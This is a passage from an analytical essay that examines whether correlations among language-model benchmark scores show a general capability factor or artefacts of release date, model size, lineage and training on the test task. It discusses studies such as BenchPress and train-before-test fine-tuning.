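Unequal intervals between releases cause a similar problem. If scores on every benchmark drift upwards over time, a model released two years after its predecessor will gain more on all of them than one released after three months. Suppose the drift over an average interval equals the standard deviation of the random steps, and the intervals have a standard deviation of half their average. Changes on different benchmarks will then correlate at about 0.2 even if the steps are independent. We can correct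 for this by subtracting the gain that the interval's length predicts before calculating the correlations.

When scores are near 100%, differences are misleading because there is no room for large gains. An alternative is to run PCA on prediction errors, as in the economic simulations described earlier. Hamilton and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for Nonstationary Series*, point out that this works for several kinds of trend, and researchers don't need to know which kind they have. Economists can fit a separate regression to each series because they have hundreds of dates. For AI models, one could pool the families and predict each score from the parent model's score on the same benchmark, then check whether a model that beats its prediction in mathematics also beats it in coding.

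This would not need an enormous dataset. With 30 parent–child pairs and ten benchmarks, a single correlation between independent steps would typically differ from zero by about 0.19 by chance. The average of all 45 correlations would differ by only about 0.03, so an average of 0.1 would stand out. The main difficulty is finding 30 pairs with scores on the same ten benchmarks from comparable tests. Pairs that overlap, because the child in one is the parent in the next, provide slightly less information than separate ones.

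If the changes correlate, a random walk with independent steps cannot fully explain them. The shared changes could still come from one ability or from developers working on every skill at once.

### What remains after subtracting a straight line

Detrending is simpler than differencing because it requires only release dates. For each benchmark, we fit a straight line to the scores over time and keep the deviations from it. This removes constant drift but leaves much of the random walk.

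To see how much, let time run from 0 to 1 and consider a single step of size 1 at time u. It raises every later score by 1, and so creates a variance of u(1 − u). Averaged over all possible times, this is 1/6. A straight line captures 3u²(1 − u)² of it, which averages 1/10. Steps are independent, so their variances add up, and detrending removes 60% of a walk's variance. The remaining variance is

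1/6 − 1/10 = 1/15.

The largest of the walk's cosine waves is nearly a straight line, and detrending removes most of it. The second wave is symmetrical about the middle of the period, so the best-fitting line through it is flat. Detrending leaves this wave unchanged, with its variance of 1/(4π²). It is now the largest component, and its share of the remaining variance is

(1/(4π²)) / (1/15) = 15/(4π²) = 38%.

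The next component explains 19%. It comes from the waves that are not symmetrical, and its variance is 1/ω², where ω = 8.99 is the smallest positive solution of tan(ω/2) = ω/2.

So the first component of detrended scores can explain 38% of the variance even when the benchmarks have nothing in common. This figure is for many benchmarks and unstandardised scores. Standardising the detrended scores lowers it to about 29%. Having few benchmarks raises it, because chance correlations between them no longer average out. A rough calculation gives about 45% for ten benchmarks with unstandardised scores, and with two benchmarks the first component always explains at least half.

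However, detrending makes the signs of the loadings informative again. Once its drift is removed, a walk is as likely to be above its trend line as below it at any given time, so the loadings of independent walks should have mixed signs. The probability that all K loadings have the same sign is again 1/2^(K − 1). An all-positive first component across a dozen varied benchmarks would therefore be much stronger evidence for common steps after detrending than before.

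The main alternative would be a shared, curved trend. Suppose every benchmark follows a curve proportional to the square of time, which starts flat and becomes steeper. A straight line captures 15/16 of the variance of such a curve. The leftover 1/16 can still be most of the remaining variance, because the line also removes most of the random walk. If the average step is as large as the steps' standard deviation, the leftover curve accounts for about 63% of the remaining variance with 20 models, and 81% with 50. All the benchmarks follow the same curve, so their loadings are positive and the result looks like a general factor.

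Real benchmark trends often bend. Krakauer fitted curves to the best score so far on each of five benchmarks, and S-shaped curves fitted best for three and straight lines for the other two. Benchmarks also bend at different times. If one is levelling off while another is still accelerating, they will deviate in opposite directions from the straight lines fitted to them, which produces loadings of opposite signs. Fitting a flexible curve to each benchmark would remove more of the trend, but it would also remove more of any general factor that rose along the same curve.

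The table gives the predictions for a long sequence of related models, assuming that the steps are independent in both walks and that researchers did not choose benchmarks because their scores were rising.

| Pattern | Common factor | Walks without drift | Walks that all drift upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component, raw scores | Depends on the strength of the factor | About 61% | Approaches 100% as models are added |
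| Signs of its loadings | All the same | Mixed; all agree with probability 1/2^(K − 1) | All the same |
| Later components | Level off if noise is equal | Shrink as 1/k² | Shrink steadily, as in a detrended walk |
| Second component over time | No fixed shape, but a U if benchmarks saturate at different times | U-shaped | U-shaped |
| Loadings in a later period | Similar, including small differences | Unrelated | All positive, but small differences do not recur |
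| First component after linear detrending, raw scores | Depends on how far the factor departs from a line | About 38%, mixed signs | About 38%, mixed signs |
| Correlations between changes within a family | Positive | About zero | About zero, after allowing for unequal intervals |

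## What is left of the factor when release date, size and lineage are taken out?

Release date is the easiest of the three to remove, because developers publish it even when they keep everything else about a model secret. Krakauer took the 19 models that have results on all five of his main benchmarks, removed the time trend from their scores, and ran PCA on what was left. Release date accounts for 47% of the variance in school mathematics scores and 72% in graduate-level science, with the other three benchmarks in between. Removing the trend lowers the share of variance explained by the first component from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks are still positive, ranging from 0.47 to 0.90 with an average of 0.71.

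The drop from 90% to 77% understates how much shared variance is lost when release date is taken out, because explained variance is a share of the total, and detrending shrinks the total too. Krakauer compares the average correlation of 0.71 after detrending with 0.82 before it, but the 0.82 comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. For the five benchmarks here, a first component of 90% implies an average correlation of about 0.87 before detrending. If release date accounts for 60% of the variance on a typical benchmark, the deviations from the trend keep the other 40%, and a correlation of 0.71 between them corresponds to 0.71 × 0.4, or 0.28, on the original scale. On that assumption, about one third of what the benchmarks had in common (0.28 out of 0.87) is left after release date is taken out.

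### Is the remaining third a random walk?

Independent random walks also have a large first component after detrending. It explains about 38% of the variance when there are many benchmarks and the scores are raw. With only five benchmarks and standardised scores, the share rises to about 45% by a rough calculation, still far below 77%.

The correlations are stronger evidence. After detrending, two independent random walks typically have a correlation of about 0.4 in size, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The average of ten such correlations would therefore typically differ from zero by only about 0.12, and Krakauer's average is six times that. It adds little that all ten are positive, since five independent walks would have loadings of the same sign one time in 16.

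Krakauer's significance test cannot show this, because it compares the detrended scores with shuffled ones. The first component explains more than 41% of the variance in only one in 20 shuffled tables of this shape. In independent random walks it explains around 45%, so they would often pass the same test.

A smooth, curved trend shared by all five benchmarks might explain some of the remaining correlation, but it cannot explain why GPT-4 scored so far above Llama 2 70B Chat, which came out four months later. Krakauer's full table also includes Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three versions of one model that Anthropic announced together at different sizes and prices. A time trend predicts the same score for all three, so if Opus beats Haiku on every benchmark, removing the trend leaves that difference in the data. Much of the remaining correlation probably comes from such gaps between models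 released around the same time, whether between leading and lagging developers or between expensive and cheap models.

### Models released within a few months of each other

Another way to limit the effect of time is to compare only models from the same period. On the five benchmarks, the first component explains 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer argues that there is almost no time trend within such short periods, so he interprets the fall as real and attributes it to developers starting to specialise. He also thinks it is no coincidence that the 77% matches the figure for all models after detrending.

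However, the first period lasts 13 months. At the average rate of progress in Krakauer's data, scores on competition mathematics would rise by 37 percentage points in that time, which is not a negligible trend. If analysing short periods measured the same thing as detrending, the 92% should also match the detrended figure.

A narrower range of models could also explain the fall. The two percentages correspond to average correlations of 0.90 and 0.71. Halving the general factor's standard deviation would produce about that drop without any specialisation. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left the later models less room to differ.

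With so few models, chance can also distort the correlations. A single correlation of 0.71 across seven models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.95. The results for the two periods do suggest that models released at about the same time differ in overall level, but they are too imprecise to show whether the factor is weakening.

### Subtracting the factor itself

Krakauer also removed the first component from the original scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that once the general factor is removed, models gain in one area at the expense of another.

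The average is almost exactly what arithmetic requires. The five loadings are nearly equal, so removing the first component is much the same as subtracting each model's average standardised score. What remains adds up to about zero for every model, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With K benchmarks of equal variance, the remaining correlations must average

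−1/(K − 1),

which is −0.25 for five benchmarks. Subtracting each row's average from five columns of random numbers gives the same result.

Only the pattern around that average is informative. School mathematics still correlates with short programming tasks at 0.53, and competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science at 0.59. But school mathematics and graduate-level science correlate negatively, at −0.80. These correlations show the same contrast as his second component, which may partly reflect how difficult the tests are.

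### Why factor models confuse size with capability

Krakauer's table has parameter counts for only 13 of its 39 models, so it cannot show how much of the factor comes from size. Developers of open models do publish these counts. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses the scores of 4,395 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks within BBH, the benchmark of general reasoning. The tasks range from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them.

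Kearns first predicted each task's scores from the logarithm of the number of parameters, using an S-shaped curve that starts at the score a model would get by guessing. Size accounts for 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the task. Subtracting these predictions lowers the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. Most of the correlation between tasks therefore remains among models of similar size.

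An ordinary factor model is fitted only to the scores, by finding the factor that best reproduces their correlations. Because larger AI models do better on almost every task, that factor will correlate with size whether or not a general ability exists. In Kearns's five-factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share, and size predicted 47% of the differences between AI models on that factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's study is best explained as a stand-in for size.

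Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. It has five capabilities, and for each of them

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder.

The weight w can differ between capabilities, and the remainder allows two models of the same size to differ. Scores depend on the capabilities through the S-shaped curve. In this statistical model, three factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. One covers counting and simple parsing, and starts to rise at small sizes. Another covers tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and rises later. The third covers tracking changes over several steps, and appears mainly in the largest models.

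However, the dominant factor splits up because a curved relationship replaces the straight-line one, not because size is included. Kearns also fitted the S-shaped version without size, and the shares were almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Size still predicts 38%, 55% and 42% of the differences between models on the three main factors. That alone would make the three factors correlate at 0.4 to 0.5, and we would expect correlated factors if a more general factor lay behind them.

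Size is also a poor substitute for the factors. Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted the top fifth of its scores, using either size or capabilities estimated from the other 18 tasks. The average squared error was 3.56 for size alone, 1.47 for PCA and 1.16 for the structured model, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. If the common factor only measured size, size should have predicted the missing task about as well as the other tasks did.

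The meaning of the drop from 0.64 to 0.48 depends on how size affects models. If larger networks acquire one general ability that helps with every task, adjusting for size removes part of the real factor, and 0.48 is too low. If size instead improves many separate abilities, 0.48 is the better estimate, but it may still be too high. Models of the same size can have different base models, so hundreds of fine-tunes of one strong base would keep the correlations up even after the adjustment.

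### A correlation that changes sign

On the same leaderboard, correlations between benchmarks can depend heavily on which models are included. Across all 4,576 models, *BenchScope* reports a rank correlation of about 0.5 between MATH Level 5 and MUSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories. Among 188 models with public scores on every subtask, the correlation is −0.64. All 15 pairs of benchmarks correlate positively in the full set, but six correlate negatively in this subset, so the subset has no positive manifold.

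A small invented example shows how such a reversal can happen:

| Model | Group | Mathematics | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak | 10 | 20 |
| B | Weak | 20 | 30 |
| C | Weak | 30 | 10 |
| D | Strong | 50 | 60 |
| E | Strong | 60 | 70 |
| F | Strong | 70 | 50 |

Within each group, mathematics and stories correlate at −0.5. Across all six models they correlate at 0.79, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox, and the first component explains 89% of the variance, with equal positive loadings. The component mostly measures which group a model belongs to. It correctly ranks D, E and F above A, B and C, which are worse at both tests, but it is misleading about differences within a group. F, for example, is the best of the strong models at mathematics and the worst at stories.

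*BenchScope* attributes the reversal on the leaderboard to model size, but the correlations it reports do not support this. Both correlations keep their sign when size is held constant. The one in the full set falls from about 0.5 to 0.32, and the one in the subset goes from −0.64 to −0.63. Within the subset, the correlation is −0.68 among models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 among larger ones. Yet the correlation is positive in all seven subpopulations of the full leaderboard that *BenchScope* examines, some of which group models by size.

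How the 188 models came to be in the subset may matter more. According to *BenchScope*, well-known models are over-represented in it, and a model usually becomes well known by being good overall. Selecting for overall strength generally lowers correlations, because a model that is weak on one test has to be strong on another to qualify. In the invented table, keeping only models with a combined score above 100 leaves D, E and F, and the correlation turns negative. *BenchScope* also suggests differences in training style as a possible cause.

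Size does affect some of the other correlations. Instruction following and MUSR correlate at −0.31 in the subset, and at −0.61 when size is held constant. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, which partly masked the negative correlation between them.

Among Krakauer's 19 models, competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlate at 0.86 after detrending, but similar tests correlate at −0.34 among the 188 open models. A mixed population can therefore have a dominant first component even when there is no common factor within each group, or when skills trade off against each other. To find out whether improving a model's mathematics would improve its other skills, we need to compare models that differ in little else.

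### Contributors, tuning and the effect of size

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) account for both size and part of a model's origin. They analyse 4,287 models from the same leaderboard, mostly using answers to individual questions. Their first method is confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers decide in advance which factors each question can depend on, then test how well that structure reproduces the correlations. Because the leaderboard has more than 20,000 questions, they repeatedly draw small random samples of them and compare six structures on each sample.

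The researchers chose a bifactor model, with a general factor and a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. It scores 0.84 on a standard index where 1 is a perfect fit. A model with six unrelated abilities scores only 0.34, which is strong evidence that the benchmarks have something in common. But a model with six abilities that may correlate freely, and no general factor, scores 0.80. The bifactor model predicts held-back answers much better than this correlated model, but the model with six unrelated abilities predicts them just as well as the bifactor model.

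The benchmark-specific factors also seem only weakly related to the benchmarks. When Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks and refitted the bifactor model, the index fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. This whole step treats related models as separate cases, and the researchers allow for dependence between them only in later analyses.

One of those analyses divides the variance in total scores among its sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks account for 43%, contributors for about 9%, the model's architecture and generation for 4%, and the type of tuning for 2%. Excluding the variance due to difficulty, the contributors' share is about 15%. Contributors are mainly accounts on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the leaderboard. They don't correspond to base models, because an account can upload fine-tunes of several bases and many accounts can use the same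 base.

The 9% measures how much better or worse a contributor's models are on all the benchmarks together. Another 4% comes from contributors whose models do unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. Contributors therefore differ more in overall level than in their pattern of strengths, as we would expect with a general factor. For the type of tuning, the reverse is true, with 2% for overall level and 5% for particular benchmarks. Tuning seems to change what a model is good at more than how good it is overall.

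The last analysis relates the factors to size, controlling for contributor and type of tuning. A tenfold increase in parameters raises the general factor by 1.05, or roughly one standard deviation. Of the six benchmark-specific factors, only MMLU-Pro's also rises substantially, by 0.52, and the other five change by 0.13 or less. Larger models therefore do better at mathematics or science mainly because they score higher on the general factor. By contrast, models that use a chat template, a standard format for conversations, score 1.82 higher on the instruction-following factor and 0.22 lower on the general one.

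Hardy and colleagues also report how stable the effect of size is, using the index

slope² / (slope² + variance of the slope).

It is 0.97 for the general factor and 0.53 for raw benchmark scores. At 0.53, the slope's standard deviation is 94% of the slope itself, so extra parameters will hardly help in many settings. At 0.97, the standard deviation is only 18% of the slope. Size therefore seems to affect general capability much more consistently than it affects raw scores.

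But the two indices measure different kinds of variation. The index for raw scores covers differences between benchmarks, contributors, architectures and types of tuning, and differences between benchmarks alone account for 30% of the total. The index for the general factor covers differences between random samples of questions. Its value of 0.97 means that the estimated slope hardly depends on which questions are sampled, not that size has the same effect in every model family. Hardy and colleagues warn that the two numbers are not directly exchangeable.

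### The missing comparison

Across large and varied collections of models, adjusting for release date or size weakens the correlations between benchmarks, but most stay clearly positive. Larger models also tend to score higher on the general factor in both studies that test this. Three of the four studies use models from the same leaderboard, so their results are not fully independent.

None of the four studies removes release date, size and lineage together. Krakauer adjusts only for date, and Kearns and *BenchScope* only for size. Hardy and colleagues include size, contributor and type of tuning, but not release date, when they estimate what affects the general factor. They do not report how strongly the benchmarks correlate after these adjustments. We cannot estimate the combined effect by adding the separate reductions, because the adjustments overlap. All fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B, for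 example, have the same ancestry and nearly the same size, and none can be older than the base model.

That overlap makes it fairly simple to remove differences in size and ancestry between bases. For each fine-tune, we could subtract the average scores of all fine-tunes of the same base, adjust for release date, standardise what remains and correlate it across benchmarks. Jin and colleagues came close to this by running separate PCAs for eight base models, but they apparently did not standardise the scores.

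Even a positive result would only show that some fine-tuning helps or harms many skills at once. Most progress in AI comes from new base models. For those, we would need to correlate the changes in benchmark scores from one base model to its successor, correcting for the increase in size and the time between releases, which none of the four studies does.

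## Can prediction or experiment confirm a general factor?

PCA fits the first component to existing scores as closely as any weighted sum can fit them, whatever produced the scores. A successful forecast is stronger evidence because it could have been wrong. But forecasts succeed whenever new models resemble old ones, and AI models resemble their predecessors for reasons that need not involve a general ability. An experiment can rule out this resemblance as an explanation. If researchers copy one model and train only some of the copies in mathematics, all the copies have the same ancestry and size, so a consistent difference in coding scores between the trained and untrained copies must come from the training.

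### Filling in a scorecard from a few results

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, present BenchPress, a program that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the ones it already has. They collected public scores from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards. These covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores for 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. They then merged variants of the same model or benchmark so that a program couldn't predict one variant's score by copying another's. They kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. The resulting score matrix has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 2,604 of its cells (23.3%).

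A table of scores has rank 2 if each model and each benchmark can be given two numbers so that every score equals the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude from two tests that their table is approximately rank 2.

In the first test, they hid some of the scores and filled them in using different numbers of factors. The error was lowest with two factors and rose with more. They also set aside the newest 17 models and predicted a third of each one's scores from its other scores and those of the older models. Two factors still did best when the scores were transformed as described below, but on the raw scores one, two and three factors did about equally well.

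The second test uses blocks of the matrix with no missing scores:

| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These blocks are too small to tell us much. Six models can have only five components, and in a random walk of six models without drift, the first two components would explain about 81% of the variance. Drift would raise that share. The block with 42 models has only four benchmarks, and a walk of that length with moderate drift could also have a first component that explains 90% of the variance.

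The first test does test prediction, but it doesn't show that the scores depend on only two factors. BenchPress has to estimate each extra factor from a table that is three quarters empty, and badly estimated factors make predictions worse. The error can therefore be lowest at two factors even if the scores depend on ten. In Moore and Ahmed's influenza simulation, maps with more than two dimensions did not improve predictions, even though the walk had 100 dimensions.

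Other data need more components. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, counted how many components it takes to explain 90% of the variance in three score matrices. It took two for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, six for 263 models on 56 text-embedding tasks (in which a model turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search), and eight for 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards. Smola also found that in an earlier BenchPress matrix of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well.

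### How BenchPress makes a prediction

BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)), known as its logit. This stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together. A rise from 50% to 59% adds 0.36 to the logit, while a rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.40. The program then standardises each benchmark and fits

score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + two-factor correction.

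The model offset comes from the model's average standardised score, so it is a simple measure of general capability. The correction allows for models that are stronger on some kinds of benchmark than on others. To fit it, the program alternates between solving for the models' numbers with the benchmarks' numbers fixed and solving for the benchmarks' numbers with the models' numbers fixed. It then converts the predictions back to percentages. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe a model's scores as largely determined by two numbers, but their program uses three for each model: its offset and its position on each of two factors.

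When part of every model's scores was hidden, the method predicted the missing scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points, while predicting each benchmark's average gave an error of about ten points. The method also works on other collections of scores, though its advantage over simple guesses varies. On scores from HELM, the public suite that Burnell and colleagues analysed, its median error was 2.9 points, compared with only 4.1 for guessing each benchmark's median.

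Other comparisons help show where the accuracy comes from. The table gives each method's median error as a percentage of the true score. All methods use logits.

| Prediction method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark average | 15.6% |
| One factor | 10.1% |
| Average of the most similar models | 9.4% |
| BenchPress | 7.8% |

A method that assumes no factors, averaging the scores of the models with the most similar known scores, achieves about four fifths of BenchPress's improvement over the benchmark average. Smola found that low-rank completion, the same general kind of method as BenchPress, was not significantly better than a linear predictor that uses only the correlations between benchmarks. Successful prediction shows that the benchmarks carry overlapping information, which we knew from their correlations, but it gives little reason to prefer two factors over other descriptions of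 the overlap.

### Forecasting 27 models from earlier ones

Hiding scores at random is a lenient test, because BenchPress can use scores from models released after the one it is predicting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore ran a stricter test on 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) to GPT-5.1 (November 2025). For each, BenchPress used only the scores of models released earlier, plus a few randomly chosen scores of the new model. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

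These figures understate the forecasting error because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores in the matrix. If ten are known and their errors count as zero, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 real ones, so the reported error of 0.5 points is roughly the error on the score that BenchPress predicted best. For a typical model in the test, which has 34 scores, the median error on the scores that BenchPress had to predict would be about 6 points with five known scores and about 4.5 with ten, if errors follow a normal distribution. Both are still clearly better than the result with one known score, which the adjustment hardly changes.

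Some predictions missed by much more than the typical error. In the test with randomly hidden scores, a range had to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. Median errors differed between models by a factor of about 40. They tended to be larger for models that had low scores, had few known scores, or did not produce a chain of reasoning before answering. Benchmarks were harder to predict if they had widely spread scores, few results, or no strong correlation with another benchmark. ComplexFuncBench, which tests the use of software tools, is one of the hardest to predict from a single other benchmark. Even the best predictor was typically off by 11 points.

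Some of the strong correlations are unreliable. GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of searching the web, correlate at 0.99, but only five models have scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that nearly any two benchmarks will correlate in such a small group of leading models.

### A random walk is predictable too

In a random walk, the best forecast of a new model's score is its predecessor's score plus any drift, and the typical error is the size of one step. When the predecessor is unknown, a program can use the new model's first few scores to find an earlier model with similar scores. The error therefore falls as the program receives more scores, as it does for BenchPress, even though no general ability connects the benchmarks in the random walk.

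Some results fit this account well. BenchPress became less accurate when Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid every model whose scores correlated at 0.95 or more with the target's. They also divided the models into three groups by release date and predicted the newest group's scores from either the middle group or the oldest. The middle group gave better predictions, as we would expect if models inherit most of their scores from recent predecessors. But a general factor could produce this result too, because the oldest models are much weaker than the newest, so BenchPress would have to extrapolate further from them.

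Hiding all other models from the same developer had no clear effect, though the effect on percentage error only narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance (p = 0.011 against 0.01). Even a clear null result would not rule out inheritance, since models from different developers can train on the same text or on one another's output.

To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know whether a new model's scores help after the program already knows its predecessor. In a walk with independent steps they do not. If the gains on different benchmarks all correlate at r, then k known gains account for

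kr² / (1 + (k − 1)r)

of the variance in another gain. With a correlation of 0.3, five known gains account for 20% of the variance and reduce the typical error by 11%. With a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it by 24%.

A fair baseline would therefore take the score of the new model's parent and add the average gain for the time between the two releases. A general factor would pass the test if five of the new model's scores predicted the rest better than this baseline did. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not compare BenchPress with a baseline that uses the nearest earlier model or the release date. Their closest baseline averages the scores of the most similar models, but they use it only in the test with randomly hidden scores, where those models may be newer than the target. Their published data include release dates, so someone could run a date-based comparison now, although a parent-based one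 would also need the models' ancestry. Without such a comparison, the 27 forecasts show that scores are predictable, but not that a general factor is the reason.

### Training on the test task

Developers often use what they know about popular benchmarks when they train a model, for example by including exam-style questions in its training data. This is called training on the test task. It isn't cheating, as training on the test's answers would be, but it leaves some models much better prepared for the benchmarks than others.

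Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect in 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

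where C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage for the same computing power.

That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a percentage point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from this training than newer ones, which suggests that newer models had already received similar training.

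They tested this explanation by creating the advantage themselves. They gave some of the extra training to a copy of each of the larger older models. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the gap between newer and older models. The difference disappeared when both groups were trained further.

A related experiment shows how a narrow skill can affect several benchmarks together. ARC tests school science, and HellaSwag tests common sense. In their standard form, the model's answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the prompt, and the prompt doesn't list the options. Newer and older models did about equally well in this form. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both tests in the style of MMLU, with four lettered options, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Rewriting MMLU without the listed options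 nearly eliminated the newer models' lead on it. Much of what looked like greater knowledge was therefore skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

Skill at handling the multiple-choice format could contribute to a general factor. Nearly all of Ilić's leaderboard tests were multiple-choice, so a model that handled the format badly could lose points on most of them.

Unequal preparation can either strengthen or weaken a general factor. If some developers prepare their models for every popular benchmark and others for none, scores on those benchmarks will rise and fall together. If one developer concentrates on mathematics and another on science, the correlations between benchmarks will be weaker. We can find out which effect is larger by giving every model the same preparation.

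### Equal preparation makes the factor stronger

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) did this for 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The models come from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, GPT-2, Pythia and Yi) and have at most 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks cover language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

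The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training examples, which gave 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each copy they tried three learning rates, trained for five passes through the data, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. They then scored that version on the benchmark's test questions.

They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 0.52 means two benchmarks rank 76% of pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.76 means they do so for 88%.

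| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau between all benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average tau between NQ-Open, a question-answering test, and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| First component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Second component, all models | 13% | 7% |
| First component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

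Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe the score matrix after fine-tuning as "essentially rank one" and suggest that the other components in ordinary scores may reflect how much each model has practised particular tasks.

The benchmarks agreed more strongly after the models had been equally prepared. Agreement should have weakened if it came mainly from some models being better prepared for all the benchmarks, so unequal preparation seems to hide a general factor more than it creates one. However, the fine-tuning used to equalise preparation adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so some differences may have remained.

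Removing unfair advantages explains only part of the increase. Before fine-tuning, a weak model may score close to chance on many benchmarks, and rankings among such models are mostly noise. Fine-tuning lifts many of them above chance, so the benchmarks can distinguish between them. The choice of benchmarks also favoured agreement slightly. Zhang and colleagues excluded one test because its original ranking correlated negatively with those of 23 of the other 24 candidates, a result they attribute to an unusual prompt. They excluded five more because over a fifth of the models failed to improve with training.

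Fine-tuning could itself create the agreement, because all the scores now partly measure how well a model responds to the same training procedure. To test this, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. They used text published in 2025, after the release of all the models, so none could have seen it in training. For base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. (They excluded the Gemma models, for which the software gave unreliable measurements.) The models therefore already differed in some general way before fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text while improving its benchmark scores.

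### How much of the agreement is size?

Equal preparation leaves the size and ancestry of the models unchanged. The first component after fine-tuning rises with the computing power used to train a model, and the rankings agree much less among models of similar size:

| Parameters (billions) | Tau before fine-tuning | Tau after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
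| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks agree on which model is better in only 64% of pairs, even after fine-tuning. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. Some of the drop from agreement across all models is unavoidable, because models of similar size differ less in overall level. But much of the overall tau of 0.76 clearly comes from comparing small models with large ones.

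The separate families show the same thing. The eight Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but all trained on the same number of tokens (short pieces of text), about 300 billion. After fine-tuning, their average tau is 0.88, the highest of any family. The seven Yi models differ by less than a factor of two in computing power, and their average is only 0.30. Making a network larger thus seems to improve nearly everything, but it could do so through one ability or many separate ones.

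The result is also harder to interpret because many of the 61 models are related. They consist of 37 base models and 24 instruction-tuned versions of them, and 26 of the 61 belong to the Qwen family. Zhang and colleagues examined five families separately, and the first component explains 89% to 93% of the variance within four of them, so it isn't just a difference between families. But the models within those families differ greatly in size.

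### Training one ability and testing the others

Zhang and colleagues scored each fine-tuned model only on the benchmark it had been trained for. Their results show how well a model does on each task after training, but not whether training on one task improves performance on another. The most direct experiment would be to train each copy of a model in a different ability, such as mathematics, coding or reading comprehension, and test every copy on all the benchmarks.

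Training that raises a general factor should improve each score in proportion to its loading on that factor. Suppose mathematics has a loading of 0.9, coding 0.8 and visual puzzles 0.3. If training in mathematics works entirely by raising the general factor by half a standard deviation, mathematics scores should rise by 0.45 standard deviations, coding by 0.40 and visual puzzles by 0.15. If it improves only what is specific to mathematics, the other two scores should not change. Training in coding should raise the three scores in the same proportions if it also works entirely through the general factor.

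Such an experiment would need controls. Further training can teach a model to follow a format or write longer answers, which could raise many scores without improving any deeper ability. Some copies should therefore receive the same amount of training in the same format, but on material unrelated to the ability in question. Training can also damage skills that a model doesn't practise, which could hide a real transfer. The experiment would also need base models from several unrelated lineages, since copies of one base can show only how that base responds.

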